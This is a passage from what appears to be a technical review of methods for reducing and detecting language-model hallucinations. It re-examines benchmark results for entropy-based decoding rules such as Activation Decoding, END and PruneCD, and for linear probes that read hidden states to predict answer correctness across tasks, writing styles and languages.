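| Model and method | Truthful | Informative | Both | Refused | Truthful among informative |
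|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, greedy | 62.9 | 92.8 | 55.8 | 12.7 | 60.1 |
| 7B, DoLa | 61.1 | 97.1 | 58.5 | 7.2 | 60.2 |
| 7B, Activation Decoding | 63.2 | 95.8 | 59.1 | 9.7 | 61.7 |
| 13B, greedy | 66.5 | 91.1 | 57.5 | 13.6 | 63.1 |
| 13B, DoLa | 68.1 | 91.8 | 60.0 | 13.0 | 65.4 |
| 13B, Activation Decoding | 64.3 | 98.0 | 62.3 | 5.5 | 63.6 |
| 70B, greedy | 68.8 | 78.3 | 47.1 | 30.0 | 60.2 |
| 70B, DoLa | 71.8 | 82.5 | 54.3 | 23.0 | 65.8 |
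| 70B, Activation Decoding | 65.7 | 90.0 | 55.7 | 15.7 | 61.9 |

The paper's headline result is the 8.6-point gain in the "both" column for the 70B model. But the share of truthful answers fell by 3.1 points, while informative answers rose by 11.7 and refusals fell by 14.3. The judges scored practically every uninformative answer as truthful, so the combined score is just the truthful share plus the informative share minus 100, and the gain is 11.7 − 3.1. (The refusal rate is higher than the uninformative share, so some refusals must have counted as informative.)

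Chen and colleagues suggest that the method turned uninformative answers into informative ones but introduced some errors. The figures fit this. If the other answers stayed the same, about three-quarters of the newly informative ones were truthful, so the model had been declining many questions it could answer. This helps users who prefer an answer to a refusal. Among informative answers, however, the truthful share rose by only 1.7 points, and DoLa did better on that measure at both 13B and 70B. Most of the headline gain therefore comes from the model answering more questions.

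A 14-point fall in refusals is also surprisingly large for a rule that can shift the odds by at most 13 per cent. Perhaps many refusals began with a near-tie, or perhaps the code applied larger penalties than the printed formula allows, as the paper's pseudocode would.

In the multiple-choice version, where the model can't refuse, MC1 (the share of questions on which it ranked the best true answer first) changed by −0.5, −1.2 and +0.8 points for the three sizes. Chen and colleagues also ranked the options by entropy alone with the Llama-2-7B base model. MC1 fell from 28.5 to 27.1 per cent, so entropy picked the best answer almost as often as the model's own probabilities did. MC2 (the share of probability on true options) rose from 43.4 to 61.1 per cent, but this isn't good evidence of better ranking, because MC2 depends on how spread out the scores are as well as on their order.

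### Short factual questions

The results on the other three datasets are less dramatic but easier to interpret. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, HotpotQA contains questions that require combining several facts, and Natural Questions contains real search queries. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly match a reference (the exact-match score) for greedy decoding and Activation Decoding.

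| Model | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 44.4 → 46.4 | 19.6 → 21.0 | 21.8 → 23.0 |
| 13B | 63.0 → 64.5 | 23.8 → 25.6 | 33.1 → 35.9 |
| 70B | 73.3 → 74.2 | 30.2 → 31.6 | 40.7 → 42.4 |

Activation Decoding scores higher in all nine comparisons, by 0.9 to 2.8 points, and it also beats DoLa in all nine, by 0.1 to 1.3 points. This is decent evidence that entropy helps a little in choosing between candidates, and it fits with the roughly two-point gain in AUROC from adding entropy to token probability.

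Some of the gain comes from tuning the layer and $\lambda$ on each benchmark. When these settings were chosen on TruthfulQA instead, the 7B model's gains shrank to 0.3–0.6 points, though the larger models kept most of theirs.

Chen and colleagues also report an average relative increase of 16.1 per cent in F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, on HotpotQA. The absolute gains were 1.7, 4.7 and 4.6 points. Many of the F1 scores are lower than the exact-match scores, which would be impossible if matches had to be strict, because an exact match has an F1 of 100. The exact-match test probably also accepted longer answers that contained the reference. If so, some of the F1 gain could be due only to shorter answers.

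On 722 Natural Questions items with the 7B model, Activation Decoding took 23.4 per cent longer than greedy decoding and 7.3 per cent less time than DoLa.

### END and the growth of a token across layers

Wu and colleagues used the same form of penalty in END (cross-layer Entropy eNhanced Decoding), but with their entropy across layers, which is low when a candidate's probability rises suddenly. With $P_l(v)$ as the projected probability at layer $l$, and sums taken over a set of middle-to-upper layers, the rule for each plausible candidate is

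$$q_l(v) = \frac{P_l(v)}{\sum_k P_k(v)}, \qquad C(v) = -\sum_l q_l(v)\log q_l(v), \qquad P'(v) \propto e^{-\lambda C(v)}\,P(v)$$

(The paper's formula for $C$ lacks the minus sign, but the text makes the intended direction clear.)

This penalty can be much larger than that of Activation Decoding. Over eight layers, a candidate with the same probability in every layer has an entropy of $\log 8 \approx 2.08$, while one that appears only in the last layer has an entropy of 0. At $\lambda = 1$, the penalty multiplies the odds in favour of the second candidate by eight. Wu and colleagues used values of 1 to 3 for open-ended answers and 0.25 to 0.5 for other tasks. Even 0.25 would raise these odds by 68 per cent.

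It is less clear that END's signal tracks correctness. In the example that Wu and colleagues plot, the model is about to write "Sun", for Sun Yat-sen, but the probabilities of "Li", "Ma", "Lin" and "Chen" rise steeply too. A steep rise seems to mark tokens that could name a fact, whether or not they are correct. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, Huang (2026) similarly notes that growth across layers can reflect a fact, an instruction or an increasingly confident mistake.

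In the original tests on Llama-2-7B-chat, END scored slightly higher than Activation Decoding on TriviaQA (46.9 against 46.4) and Natural Questions (24.0 against 23.0). The tests also included FACTOR, a multiple-choice test of which continuation of a passage is factual. Activation Decoding scored 51.3 on FACTOR's news text, well below greedy decoding's 64.7, but 60.6 on its Wikipedia text, above greedy decoding's 57.0. END improved on greedy decoding by 1.0 point on news and 0.2 points on Wikipedia.

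The table below shows the open-ended TruthfulQA results alongside later results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Each cell gives the percentages of answers that were truthful, informative, and both.

| Method | Llama-2-7B-chat (Wu and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Yu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 58.4 / 80.5 / 39.4 | 88.9 / 42.0 / 37.3 |
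| DoLa | 61.9 / 86.5 / 49.0 | 79.1 / 66.5 / 52.6 |
| Activation Decoding | 55.1 / 90.5 / 46.0 | 83.7 / 54.3 / 45.4 |
| END | 66.7 / 94.1 / 61.2 | 86.7 / 47.7 / 41.4 |
| PruneCD | not tested | 92.8 / 85.2 / 79.0 |

In both columns, Activation Decoding again raises the combined score but lowers the truthful share. The scores also depend heavily on the judge. OpenAI had withdrawn the GPT-3 version that Chen and colleagues used as a judge, so Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a different one. The new judge rated 80.5 per cent of the 7B model's greedy answers as informative, compared with 92.8 per cent for the earlier judge.

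END's large advantage did not carry over to the newer model, which may be partly because Yu and colleagues wrote their own implementation. Results vary even more in *Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026), where END reduced exact match on TriviaQA from 35.7 to 24.6 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 35.2 to 13.5 for Mistral-7B, but only from 48.1 to 45.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. Yu and colleagues saw almost no change with the same Llama model (67.0 to 67.1). Such a strong penalty is presumably sensitive to its settings, so no single END result should carry much weight.

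### PruneCD and tests on newer models

PruneCD grew out of a criticism of DoLa. Yu and colleagues found that on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DoLa's rule for picking the earlier layer nearly always chose the lowest one available. That layer's projected predictions had an average entropy of 11.75, when the maximum for a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is 11.76. Subtracting an almost uniform distribution takes roughly the same amount from every token, so it hardly changes their order. (This fits DoLa's small effect on TriviaQA in the same paper, but not its ten-point drop in truthful answers on TruthfulQA.)

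PruneCD instead compares the full model with a weakened copy of itself. The researchers remove one layer at a time, see which removals hurt TruthfulQA multiple-choice accuracy most, and build the copy by skipping a few of those layers. They then score each token as

$$\log P_{\text{full}}(v) - \lambda \log P_{\text{pruned}}(v)$$

The copy's predictions are degraded but still sensible. On average, 15.5 of its top 25 tokens were also in the full model's top 25, compared with 0.43 for DoLa's early layer.

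PruneCD's combined score of 79.0 on TruthfulQA needs a caveat because, as Yu and colleagues explain, the model often writes "I have no comment" and then gives a reason, which the judges count as both truthful and informative. On TriviaQA, PruneCD scored only 0.5 points above greedy decoding.

The same paper is a useful independent test of Activation Decoding, because Yu and colleagues ran the released code and searched for good settings on each benchmark. Across three Llama models and one Mistral model, exact match rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points on TriviaQA and by 0.2 to 0.4 on Natural Questions. The largest Natural Questions gain was a net 14 questions out of 3,610. The original Activation Decoding paper also reported gains, but mostly larger ones.

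Li, You and colleagues (2026) got worse results in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping*. With LLaMA2-7B, Activation Decoding was better than ordinary decoding on seven of nine measures, by less than a point each time. With LLaMA3-8B, it was worse on all nine, by 1.1 to 5.3 points. They used an evaluation package's default settings, so the layer and $\lambda$ may have suited the older model better. Someone applying the method to a new model would have to tune it first.

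A third recent comparison probably doesn't test the method. In *Multi-Head Attention is a Multi-Player Game*, Chakrabarti and Balachundar (2026) include a baseline called "ActDec". They describe it as Activation Decoding but cite a different paper, from 2024, about detecting hallucinations from internal states. According to their appendix, the baseline halves the sampling temperature whenever the entropy of the hidden states at the prompt tokens falls below 2.0. Changing the temperature preserves the order of the candidates, so it can't move "Smell" ahead of "Hearing", and it has no effect under greedy decoding. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, ActDec left MC1 almost unchanged (0.252 to 0.251) and made the prediction of Wikipedia text 17.7 per cent worse, but these results are not evidence against the original rule.

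### Choosing better answers and detecting wrong ones

Activation Decoding could improve answers even if contextual entropy were useless for deciding which answers to check. Decoding only has to rank candidates for the same prompt, whereas a confidence signal has to compare answers to different prompts, which is harder for entropy because its raw value grows with prompt length. On Natural Questions, the 7B model still got 77 per cent of its answers wrong with the method, and we can't tell from the 1.2-point gain whether those wrong answers had high entropy.

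Net gains also don't show how often the rule is right when it changes an answer. A gain of 1.2 points could mean that it corrected 1.2 per cent of the answers and introduced no new errors, or that it corrected 6 per cent and introduced new errors in 4.8 per cent. In the second case, only 56 per cent of these changes would be improvements. Chen and colleagues say that methods of this kind frequently created new errors while fixing others, but they give no counts.

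A signal can also be good at detecting errors without improving decoding. If the model lacks the relevant knowledge, all its plausible candidates may be wrong. A warning would still be useful, but the decoder would have no better answer to choose.

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examined whether gains come from the proposed mechanism in three methods for models that describe images. Each method subtracts the predictions of a deliberately impaired run. For one of them, the size of the correction separated false "yes" answers from true ones with an AUROC of just 0.523. When random noise of similar size replaced the correction, captioning scores stayed the same or improved. Most of the captioning gain came from the filter on implausible tokens, which made random sampling behave more like greedy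 decoding.

That last explanation can't account for the gains of Activation Decoding, since Chen and colleagues already compared it with greedy decoding. The noise test would still be informative, for example with the entropies shuffled among the candidate tokens. If shuffled entropies gave the same gain of one or two points, the gain would not come from sharpness. Chen and colleagues report no such control.

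Changing the decoding rule can also make a model's output probabilities less useful as a confidence signal. *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025) measures how well these probabilities rank answers under different rules, using a score on which 0 is a random order and 100 a perfect one. For one model on TriviaQA, the score was 63.0 with greedy decoding, 61.2 with DoLa and −12.7 with SLED, another method that adjusts the output using earlier layers. The negative score means that, with SLED, the model's more probable answers were slightly more likely to be wrong.

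## Probes that read hidden states at the finished answer

Contextual entropy and END measure patterns that researchers specified in advance. A correctness probe instead learns its pattern from answers already marked right or wrong. It scores the model's answer without changing the text.

### From marked answers to a score

After grading the model's answers and saving its hidden states, researchers usually fit one probe for each combination of layer and token and keep the one that does best on validation questions. The reported AUROC should come from separate questions that were not used to fit or choose the probe. A 32-layer model with five candidate tokens gives 160 probes to choose from, so the best one's validation score would be high partly by luck.

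*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes between probes that read a hidden state just before the answer and probes that read one after the model has processed the answer. The earlier state can reflect only the question, while the later one also reflects which answer the model gave.

The approach goes back to Azaria and Mitchell (2023), who trained a small neural network on hidden states to tell true statements from false ones on five topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and tested it on a sixth. Using the middle layer of Llama 2-7b, the network averaged 83 per cent accuracy. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis et al., 2025) closely reproduced this result. But most of the false statements came from swapping in random values, as in "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34", and a model would rarely write such a sentence itself.

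### The exact answer token

Orgad and colleagues studied answers that models wrote freely, leaving out refusals. They used Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, each in a base version and an "instruct" version trained as an assistant, and ten datasets ranging from trivia to film reviews. Most datasets supplied 10,000 questions for training and 10,000 for testing. The probe was a logistic regression with default settings, applied to the output of a layer's feedforward step rather than the running sum. In preliminary tests, they found no significant difference between the two.

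Earlier probes usually read the last token of the response or of the prompt. Orgad and colleagues also probed the exact answer tokens, which they define as the tokens that, if changed, would alter whether the answer is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", these are the tokens of "Hartford". The probes' AUROC was high immediately after the prompt, fell during the response, peaked at the exact answer and rose again somewhat towards the end. Middle and later layers usually gave the highest AUROC.

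The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-7b-instruct. The output-side column shows the best of 14 scores based on logits, token probabilities or P(True). The last column uses the final token of the exact answer.

| Dataset | Best output-side score | Probe at last token | Probe at exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Questions combining facts (HotpotQA) | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
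| HotpotQA with source documents | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Search queries with source page (Natural Questions) | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Who played a film role (Movies) | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Maths word problems (Math) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Pronouns and gender stereotypes (Winobias) | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Pronouns and common sense (Winogrande) | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
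| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Moving the probe from the last token to the exact answer raises the AUROC on every dataset, by 0.04 to 0.18. On TriviaQA, a probe at the last token does worse than the best logit score, so the choice of token affects which method looks better. Taking the lowest logit within the exact answer instead of the whole response also raises its AUROC on TriviaQA, from 0.63 to 0.75.

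The probe's advantage over token probabilities is smaller for the other models. On TriviaQA, the lowest token probability within the exact answer gave an AUROC of 0.85 for the base version of Mistral-7b, slightly above the probe's 0.84. Both scored 0.82 for base Llama-3-8b, while for Llama-3-8b-instruct the probe scored 0.83 and the lowest token probability 0.79. Assistant training may make token probabilities less informative while hidden states retain more of that information, but four models are too few to tell.

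On datasets with only two or three possible answers, a probe could also do well just by detecting which answer the model gave. If a model calls too many reviews positive, its "negative" answers will be right more often, and a probe can learn this without detecting any uncertainty. One result for base Mistral-7b on MNLI looks like an example of this. The mean logit over the exact answer had an AUROC of 0.93, but the mean probability over the same tokens had an AUROC of 0.02, meaning it almost always ranked incorrect answers above correct ones. This difference would be strange if both measured how sure the model was.

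To find the exact answer, Orgad and colleagues' program searched the response for the reference answer and, where it found no match, used Mistral-7b-instruct to extract the answer. Right and wrong answers therefore tended to be located by different methods, and a small difference in where each method placed the final token might have helped the probe tell them apart. A deployed system would have no reference answer, but this needn't be a serious obstacle, because in a trial on 1,000 trivia questions, models extracted their own answers from 95 to 99 per cent of responses. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) proposes a substitute that takes less computation, the last token of the first sentence, because models often state the answer early.

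### Consistent errors and repeated samples

Orgad and colleagues tested which kinds of mistake can be detected from hidden states. They drew 30 responses per TriviaQA question at temperature 1, grouped the questions by the pattern of answers, and trained probes to recognise each group from the hidden states of the greedy response alone. Across the four models, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions with more than ten distinct answers and 0.81 to 0.88 for those the model mostly got right. It was only 0.59 to 0.67 for consistent errors, where at least half the samples gave the same wrong answer.

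When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7b-instruct consistently erred, answering "Caerleon" 29 times and the correct "Blaenavon" once. Checking whether samples agree would not catch this mistake, so it is discouraging that hidden states identify such cases poorly. However, the low AUROC does not directly measure missed errors, because the probe had to separate consistent errors from scattered ones as well as from correct answers. The corresponding AUROCs on Math and Winobias were 0.69 to 0.91. Winobias questions have two candidate answers, which leaves little room for scattered errors.

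Orgad and colleagues also used the correctness probe to choose among the 30 responses. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for greedy decoding, the most frequent response, and the response with the highest probe score.

| Model | TriviaQA | Math | Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | 63 / 65 / 62 | 25 / 49 / 60 | 69 / 62 / 83 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 63 / 67 / 71 | 55 / 57 / 70 | 77 / 77 / 79 |
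| Llama-3-8b | 66 / 68 / 68 | 30 / 62 / 70 | 73 / 66 / 84 |
| Llama-3-8b-instruct | 69 / 71 / 73 | 89 / 91 / 91 | 75 / 76 / 83 |

The probe beat the majority vote in nine of twelve cases, tied in two and lost in one. This is decent evidence that the probe can distinguish between answers to the same question, which a measure of question difficulty could not do.

Orgad and colleagues put more weight on the trivia questions that Mistral-7b-instruct repeatedly got wrong but answered correctly at least once. On these, the probe picked a correct response 53 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent for greedy decoding. They conclude that a model can encode the right answer internally and still keep producing a wrong one. But any method that favours rare answers would do well on these questions. If the model's answers were "Caerleon" and "Blaenavon" and one was correct, a coin toss between them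 would be right half the time, however often each came up. Where the model was mostly but not always right, the probe scored 89 per cent and the majority vote 99, so the probe also rejected many correct answers.

Servedio and colleagues controlled for question difficulty more thoroughly. They asked Llama 2-7b and OPT-6.7b each TriviaQA question ten times, had GPT-4o mini mark the answers, and kept only the questions that the model got right about half the time. They trained the same type of probe as Azaria and Mitchell on questions from 13 of 14 quiz websites and tested it on the remaining one. Average accuracy was between 55 and 60 per cent in every layer they tried, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

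The same probes did much better on more plausible false statements. Servedio and colleagues rebuilt the earlier dataset with false values to which the language model assigned high probability, and left out facts it didn't seem to have learned. A Llama 2-7b probe trained on the original statements classified 74 per cent of the new ones correctly, and one trained on the new statements reached 77 per cent. The original accuracy of 83 per cent was therefore only partly due to crude falsehoods. Accuracy dropped more on answers that the model had generated itself.

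It is hard to say how far this conflicts with Orgad and colleagues' results, because the two tests differed. On trivia questions where a right and a wrong answer were about equally common, their probe picked the right one 54 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the model. That probe was only used to rank answers to the same question, and it read the exact answer token. Servedio and colleagues applied one threshold to all questions and read the last token, which worked less well in most of Orgad and colleagues' tests.

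### Transfer between tasks

So far, training and test questions have mostly come from the same dataset. To test transfer, Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and applied it to the others. Two of their choices favoured transfer. They used the layer and token that worked best on the test dataset, and they counted a reversed ranking as a success, so an AUROC of 0.2 became 0.8.

Most of the results were above 0.5, but little of the advantage remained when Orgad and colleagues subtracted the AUROC of the lowest logit within the exact answer, a baseline that needs no training. This weakens the case for a signal common to all tasks. Probes beat the logits mainly when the training and test datasets called for similar skills. One such group was TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies, which all test recall of facts, and another was Winobias, Winogrande and MNLI, which involve common-sense reasoning.

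Orgad and colleagues argue that models have several "skill-specific" signals of truthfulness rather than a universal one, because a probe trained on trivia did not work on sentiment or common sense. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) offers some support, since its probe, used during reasoning, transferred in both directions between two maths benchmarks, the school-level GSM8K and the much harder OlympiadBench.

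The subtraction is inconclusive, because a transferred probe that predicts correctness only as well as the logits may still add information to them. A failed transfer shows only that this probe didn't learn a common signal, and one may still exist.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, looked at the geometry more directly. Instead of fitting a classifier, they took fifty multiple-choice questions and averaged the difference between the hidden state for the correct option and the mean hidden state for the wrong ones. Each hidden state comes from the last token of the question and answer together, and they scaled it to length one. If $u_k$ is the state for the correct option of question $k$, and $r_k$ is the mean state for its wrong options, the direction is

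$$g = \frac{D}{|D|}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{k=1}^{50} (u_k - r_k)$$

The score of a new answer with hidden state $u$ is the dot product $g\cdot u$. Subtracting the wrong options' hidden states is essential. When the researchers subtracted the hidden state for an empty answer instead, the result mostly captured whether there was any answer, and in the three smallest models, using it to pick the answer was less accurate than using the model's own probabilities.

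On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the direction separated right from wrong options in Qwen-2.5-1.5B with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the option's log-probability. A logistic regression trained on the same fifty questions chose options with an accuracy within 2.1 percentage points of the direction's on every model and task compared.

Transfer again depended on the task. In three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, choosing answers with the ARC direction instead of log-probability raised accuracy on high-school biology by 5 to 20 percentage points. It lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick a plausible continuation of a text. On TruthfulQA it raised accuracy by 5 to 13 points, but a direction computed from fifty TruthfulQA questions raised it by 38 to 45.

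Armstrong and colleagues explain this pattern by the angles between directions. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are orthogonal, and most cosines across science, biology and TruthfulQA were below 0.17 in absolute value. They infer that models store separate notions of correctness. However, their own results show that the angle poorly predicts whether a direction works on another dataset. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the science direction raised biology accuracy by 20 points even though it was nearly orthogonal to the biology direction, which brought no gain itself. Hidden states have so many dimensions that very different directions can separate the same answers.

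The method also failed on free text. When Armstrong and colleagues used the ARC direction to choose among five generated TriviaQA answers, accuracy was 35.3 per cent, against 36.0 for greedy decoding. Choosing a correct answer whenever one was available would have given 46.7. They attribute the failure to the difference in format between the short answer options used to compute the direction and the longer sentences the model wrote. This explanation remains a guess because they did not test a direction computed from generated answers.

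### Changes of style, subject and language

Switching datasets changes several things at once, such as the topic, the wording and how the wrong answers were produced. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, varied these separately. They paired each of 500 US medical licensing questions from the MedQA dataset with a right and a wrong answer, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rewrite every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, clinical notes and colloquial English.

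The researchers showed each version to four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, asked whether the answer was medically correct, and trained a probe on the hidden state just before the reply. On textbook versions of questions kept out of training, the mean AUROC was 0.775. The probe judged answers supplied to the models, so this result is weaker evidence of how well it would detect the models' own errors.

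| What changed | Mean drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Dataset: MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Dataset: MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 0.21 |

The probe did almost as well on new specialties as on those in its training data, but it barely beat guessing on MedMCQA, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.60. In the other direction, a probe trained on MedMCQA did little better, with an AUROC of 0.607 on MedQA.

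Format doesn't seem to be the reason. Mishra and colleagues had 100 MedMCQA questions rewritten as MedQA-style case descriptions, with the answers unchanged, and the AUROC stayed at 0.56. The combined effect of specialty and style would be at most 0.149, which is too small to explain the result. By elimination, they suspect the way MedMCQA's wrong answers were written, though they didn't test this directly.

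The drop for writing style is less certain than it appears in the table, because the researchers picked the best layer separately for each style. Under other rules for choosing the layer, the drop ranged from 0.08 to 0.16, so it could be larger than the drop on MMLU-medical, though still smaller than the one on MedMCQA. On 84 questions that real patients had posted online, the AUROC was 0.70 and 0.68 for the two larger models, but 0.61 and 0.54 for the smaller ones.

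Switching languages changes the wording more radically. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained probes on French answers and tested them on five other languages without further training. They used two open-ended question sets, each with the same questions in every language. MKQA is drawn from real search queries, and the other set is adapted from the exam collection Global-MMLU. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B wrote the answers, and GPT-4.1 marked them. The probe's input was a learned weighted average of the hidden states from all layers at the last answer token. The table gives the French-trained probe's AUROC for Qwen3 8B and, in brackets, the difference from a probe trained on the test language.

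| Test language | MKQA | Global-MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Spanish | 0.82 (−0.01) | 0.74 (−0.03) |
| English | 0.70 (−0.08) | 0.72 (−0.04) |
| Polish | 0.73 (−0.09) | 0.75 (−0.04) |
| Russian | 0.80 (+0.01) | 0.72 (−0.08) |
| Japanese | 0.64 (−0.23) | 0.72 (−0.07) |

A probe trained only on French answers did almost as well on Spanish as a probe trained on Spanish, and it beat chance in every language. This is good evidence for a signal that doesn't depend on particular words. Kyriakou and colleagues attribute the drop in performance on other languages mainly to their linguistic distance from French. The Japanese result on MKQA fits that explanation, but the probe does worse on English than on Russian there, so distance can't be the whole explanation.

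The middle layers seem to contain most of the information that transfers. Removing them from the weighted average worsened the probe's performance, whereas removing later layers sometimes improved it, perhaps because later layers contain more information specific to French.

A probe transferred to a new language can do worse than the length-adjusted likelihood of the answer, which needs no training. On the Japanese MKQA questions, the likelihood had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.64 for the probe. For Russian, the two were close on both datasets.

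### How a shared signal and local signals can coexist

A simple model shows how successful and failed transfers can both occur. Suppose that right and wrong answers in dataset A differ on average by the vector $s + a$, and those in dataset B by $s + b$. The part $s$ is common to all datasets, while $a$ and $b$ are local. If the three parts are orthogonal, the local parts are equally long, and $s$ accounts for a fifth of the squared length of each sum, then

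$$\cos(s+a,\; s+b) = \frac{|s|^2}{|s|^2+|a|^2} = 0.2$$

A probe that follows $s + a$ will get most of its success on A from the local part $a$, which doesn't help on B. If $a$ and $b$ partly oppose each other, the probe may even rank B's answers in reverse. Averaging the directions from three datasets leaves the shared part $s$ unchanged but cuts the squared length of the local part to a third. The cosine with a fourth dataset's direction then rises from 0.2 to 0.29, and it approaches 0.45 as more datasets are averaged.

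In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, a dataset built from questions, passages and answers, so they usually ranked wrong answers above right ones. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, and its direction had a cosine of only 0.08 with that of the TruthfulQA probe. The high score may partly reflect differences in style between HaluEval's right and wrong answers. Training on three datasets improved transfer to a fourth for all five assistant-trained models. For Mistral-7B, the AUROC rose by 42 points on science questions and 33 on common-sense ones.

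*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes for five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B worked on one another's data. Probes trained on sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, did not transfer to those five types. Probes for a form of lying with inverted expectations also failed to transfer, with an AUROC of about 0.28. A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one, so there is a direction that suits all of them. That probe might still fail on a new type, because its training data covered every type it was tested on. Sycophancy was also closer to the other types in base models than in chat models, so assistant training may have separated the signals.

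Mishra and colleagues also found that training on varied data helped. A probe trained on a mix of all four writing styles, with the same number of facts, gained 0.061 in AUROC on the three non-textbook styles, recovering close to two-thirds of the original loss. It lost at most 0.03 on textbook prose.

The choice of layer can matter as much as the data. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple affirmative statements and tested them on negated versions. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated ones was close to 0, so they rated almost every false statement above the true ones. Probes trained on the same data in the middle layers handled both. Validation on affirmative statements alone can't reveal the problem, because probes from all these layers do equally well on them.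 To get a probe that transfers, a researcher would have to choose the layer using a dataset unlike the training data.

Probe performance differs a good deal between models, even with the same datasets and procedure. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) transferred probes between three question sets and compared their accuracy with always guessing the more common outcome. The Llama model's probes beat this baseline by 18.9 percentage points on their own dataset and by 15.2 on the others. The Gemma model's probes also did well on their own dataset, but after transfer they were on average worse than the baseline, with the sharpest drops on PopQA. The Qwen model's probes barely beat the baseline even on their own dataset.

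## Probes that read hidden states before the answer and during reasoning

A probe at the exact answer token can only score an answer the model has already written. If the question's hidden states were enough to predict correctness, a system could decline the question or pass it to a stronger model before generating an answer. But a question-only probe has a limit that better training can't remove.

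### One score for every answer

The hidden state at the end of the question depends only on the prompt, so if a model samples ten answers to the same question, the probe gives all ten the same score. If six are right, the best possible score is 0.6, the model's success rate on that question. An identical score cannot separate the right answers from the wrong ones, so the AUROC among these ten answers is 0.5 however good the probe is.

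Greedy decoding is a partial exception because the prompt then also determines the answer. But to use this, a probe would have to predict the result of everything the model computes after the hidden state it reads. In practice, the probe probably still estimates how often the model answers similar questions correctly.

Let $\mu$ be the success rate on a question, $s$ the probe's score, and $y$ the outcome of one sampled answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The expected Brier score splits into two parts:

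$$\mathbb{E}\left[(s-y)^2\right] = (s-\mu)^2 + \mu(1-\mu)$$

The last term is the sampling noise described earlier, which is 0.24 when $\mu = 0.6$. A score of 0.9 would add 0.09. Yang and colleagues prove this identity for a whole dataset and measure capability calibration by the first term alone, averaged over questions. They stress that capability and response calibration have different ideal scores, since a score that takes the answer into account should be 0 or 1. For a question-only probe, however, the last term does not depend on $s$, so $s = \mu$ is the best score under both measures.

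The difference between a model's success rate and the result of one attempt matters more when the model can try again. At a success rate of 0.6, four independent attempts have a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one right answer, but the result of a single attempt is a poor predictor of whether repeated attempts will succeed. Yang and colleagues predicted whether Qwen3-8B would solve competition problems from the MATH-500 set within 64 attempts. Using the outcome of one sampled answer as the success rate gave a mean squared error of 0.154, compared with 0.013 for a linear probe on the question.

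### Predicting measured success rates

Yang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model and dataset. Each probe averages the last prompt token's hidden states over all layers. To estimate the success rates against which they compared the probes' predictions, they sampled 100 answers to every test question, which still leaves a standard error of five percentage points when the true rate is 50 per cent.

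The researchers compared the probe with two prompted methods, stated confidence and a version of P(True) that asks whether the model can answer the question. They tested both methods with and without recalibration on the probe's training questions. The table shows the probe's capability Brier score, followed by the best score from either method, recalibrated or not. Lower scores are better.

| Dataset | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
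|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.110 / 0.167 | 0.116 / 0.148 | 0.103 / 0.081 |
| Hard factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.013 / 0.014 | 0.031 / 0.027 | 0.026 / 0.022 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.036 / 0.039 | 0.038 / 0.039 | 0.029 / 0.025 |
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 0.037 / 0.050 | 0.047 / 0.074 | 0.022 / 0.019 |
| Harder competition maths (AIME) | 0.109 / 0.154 | 0.058 / 0.090 | 0.097 / 0.055 |
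| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 0.100 / 0.120 | 0.099 / 0.103 | 0.088 / 0.075 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.107 / 0.121 | 0.157 / 0.124 | 0.146 / 0.090 |

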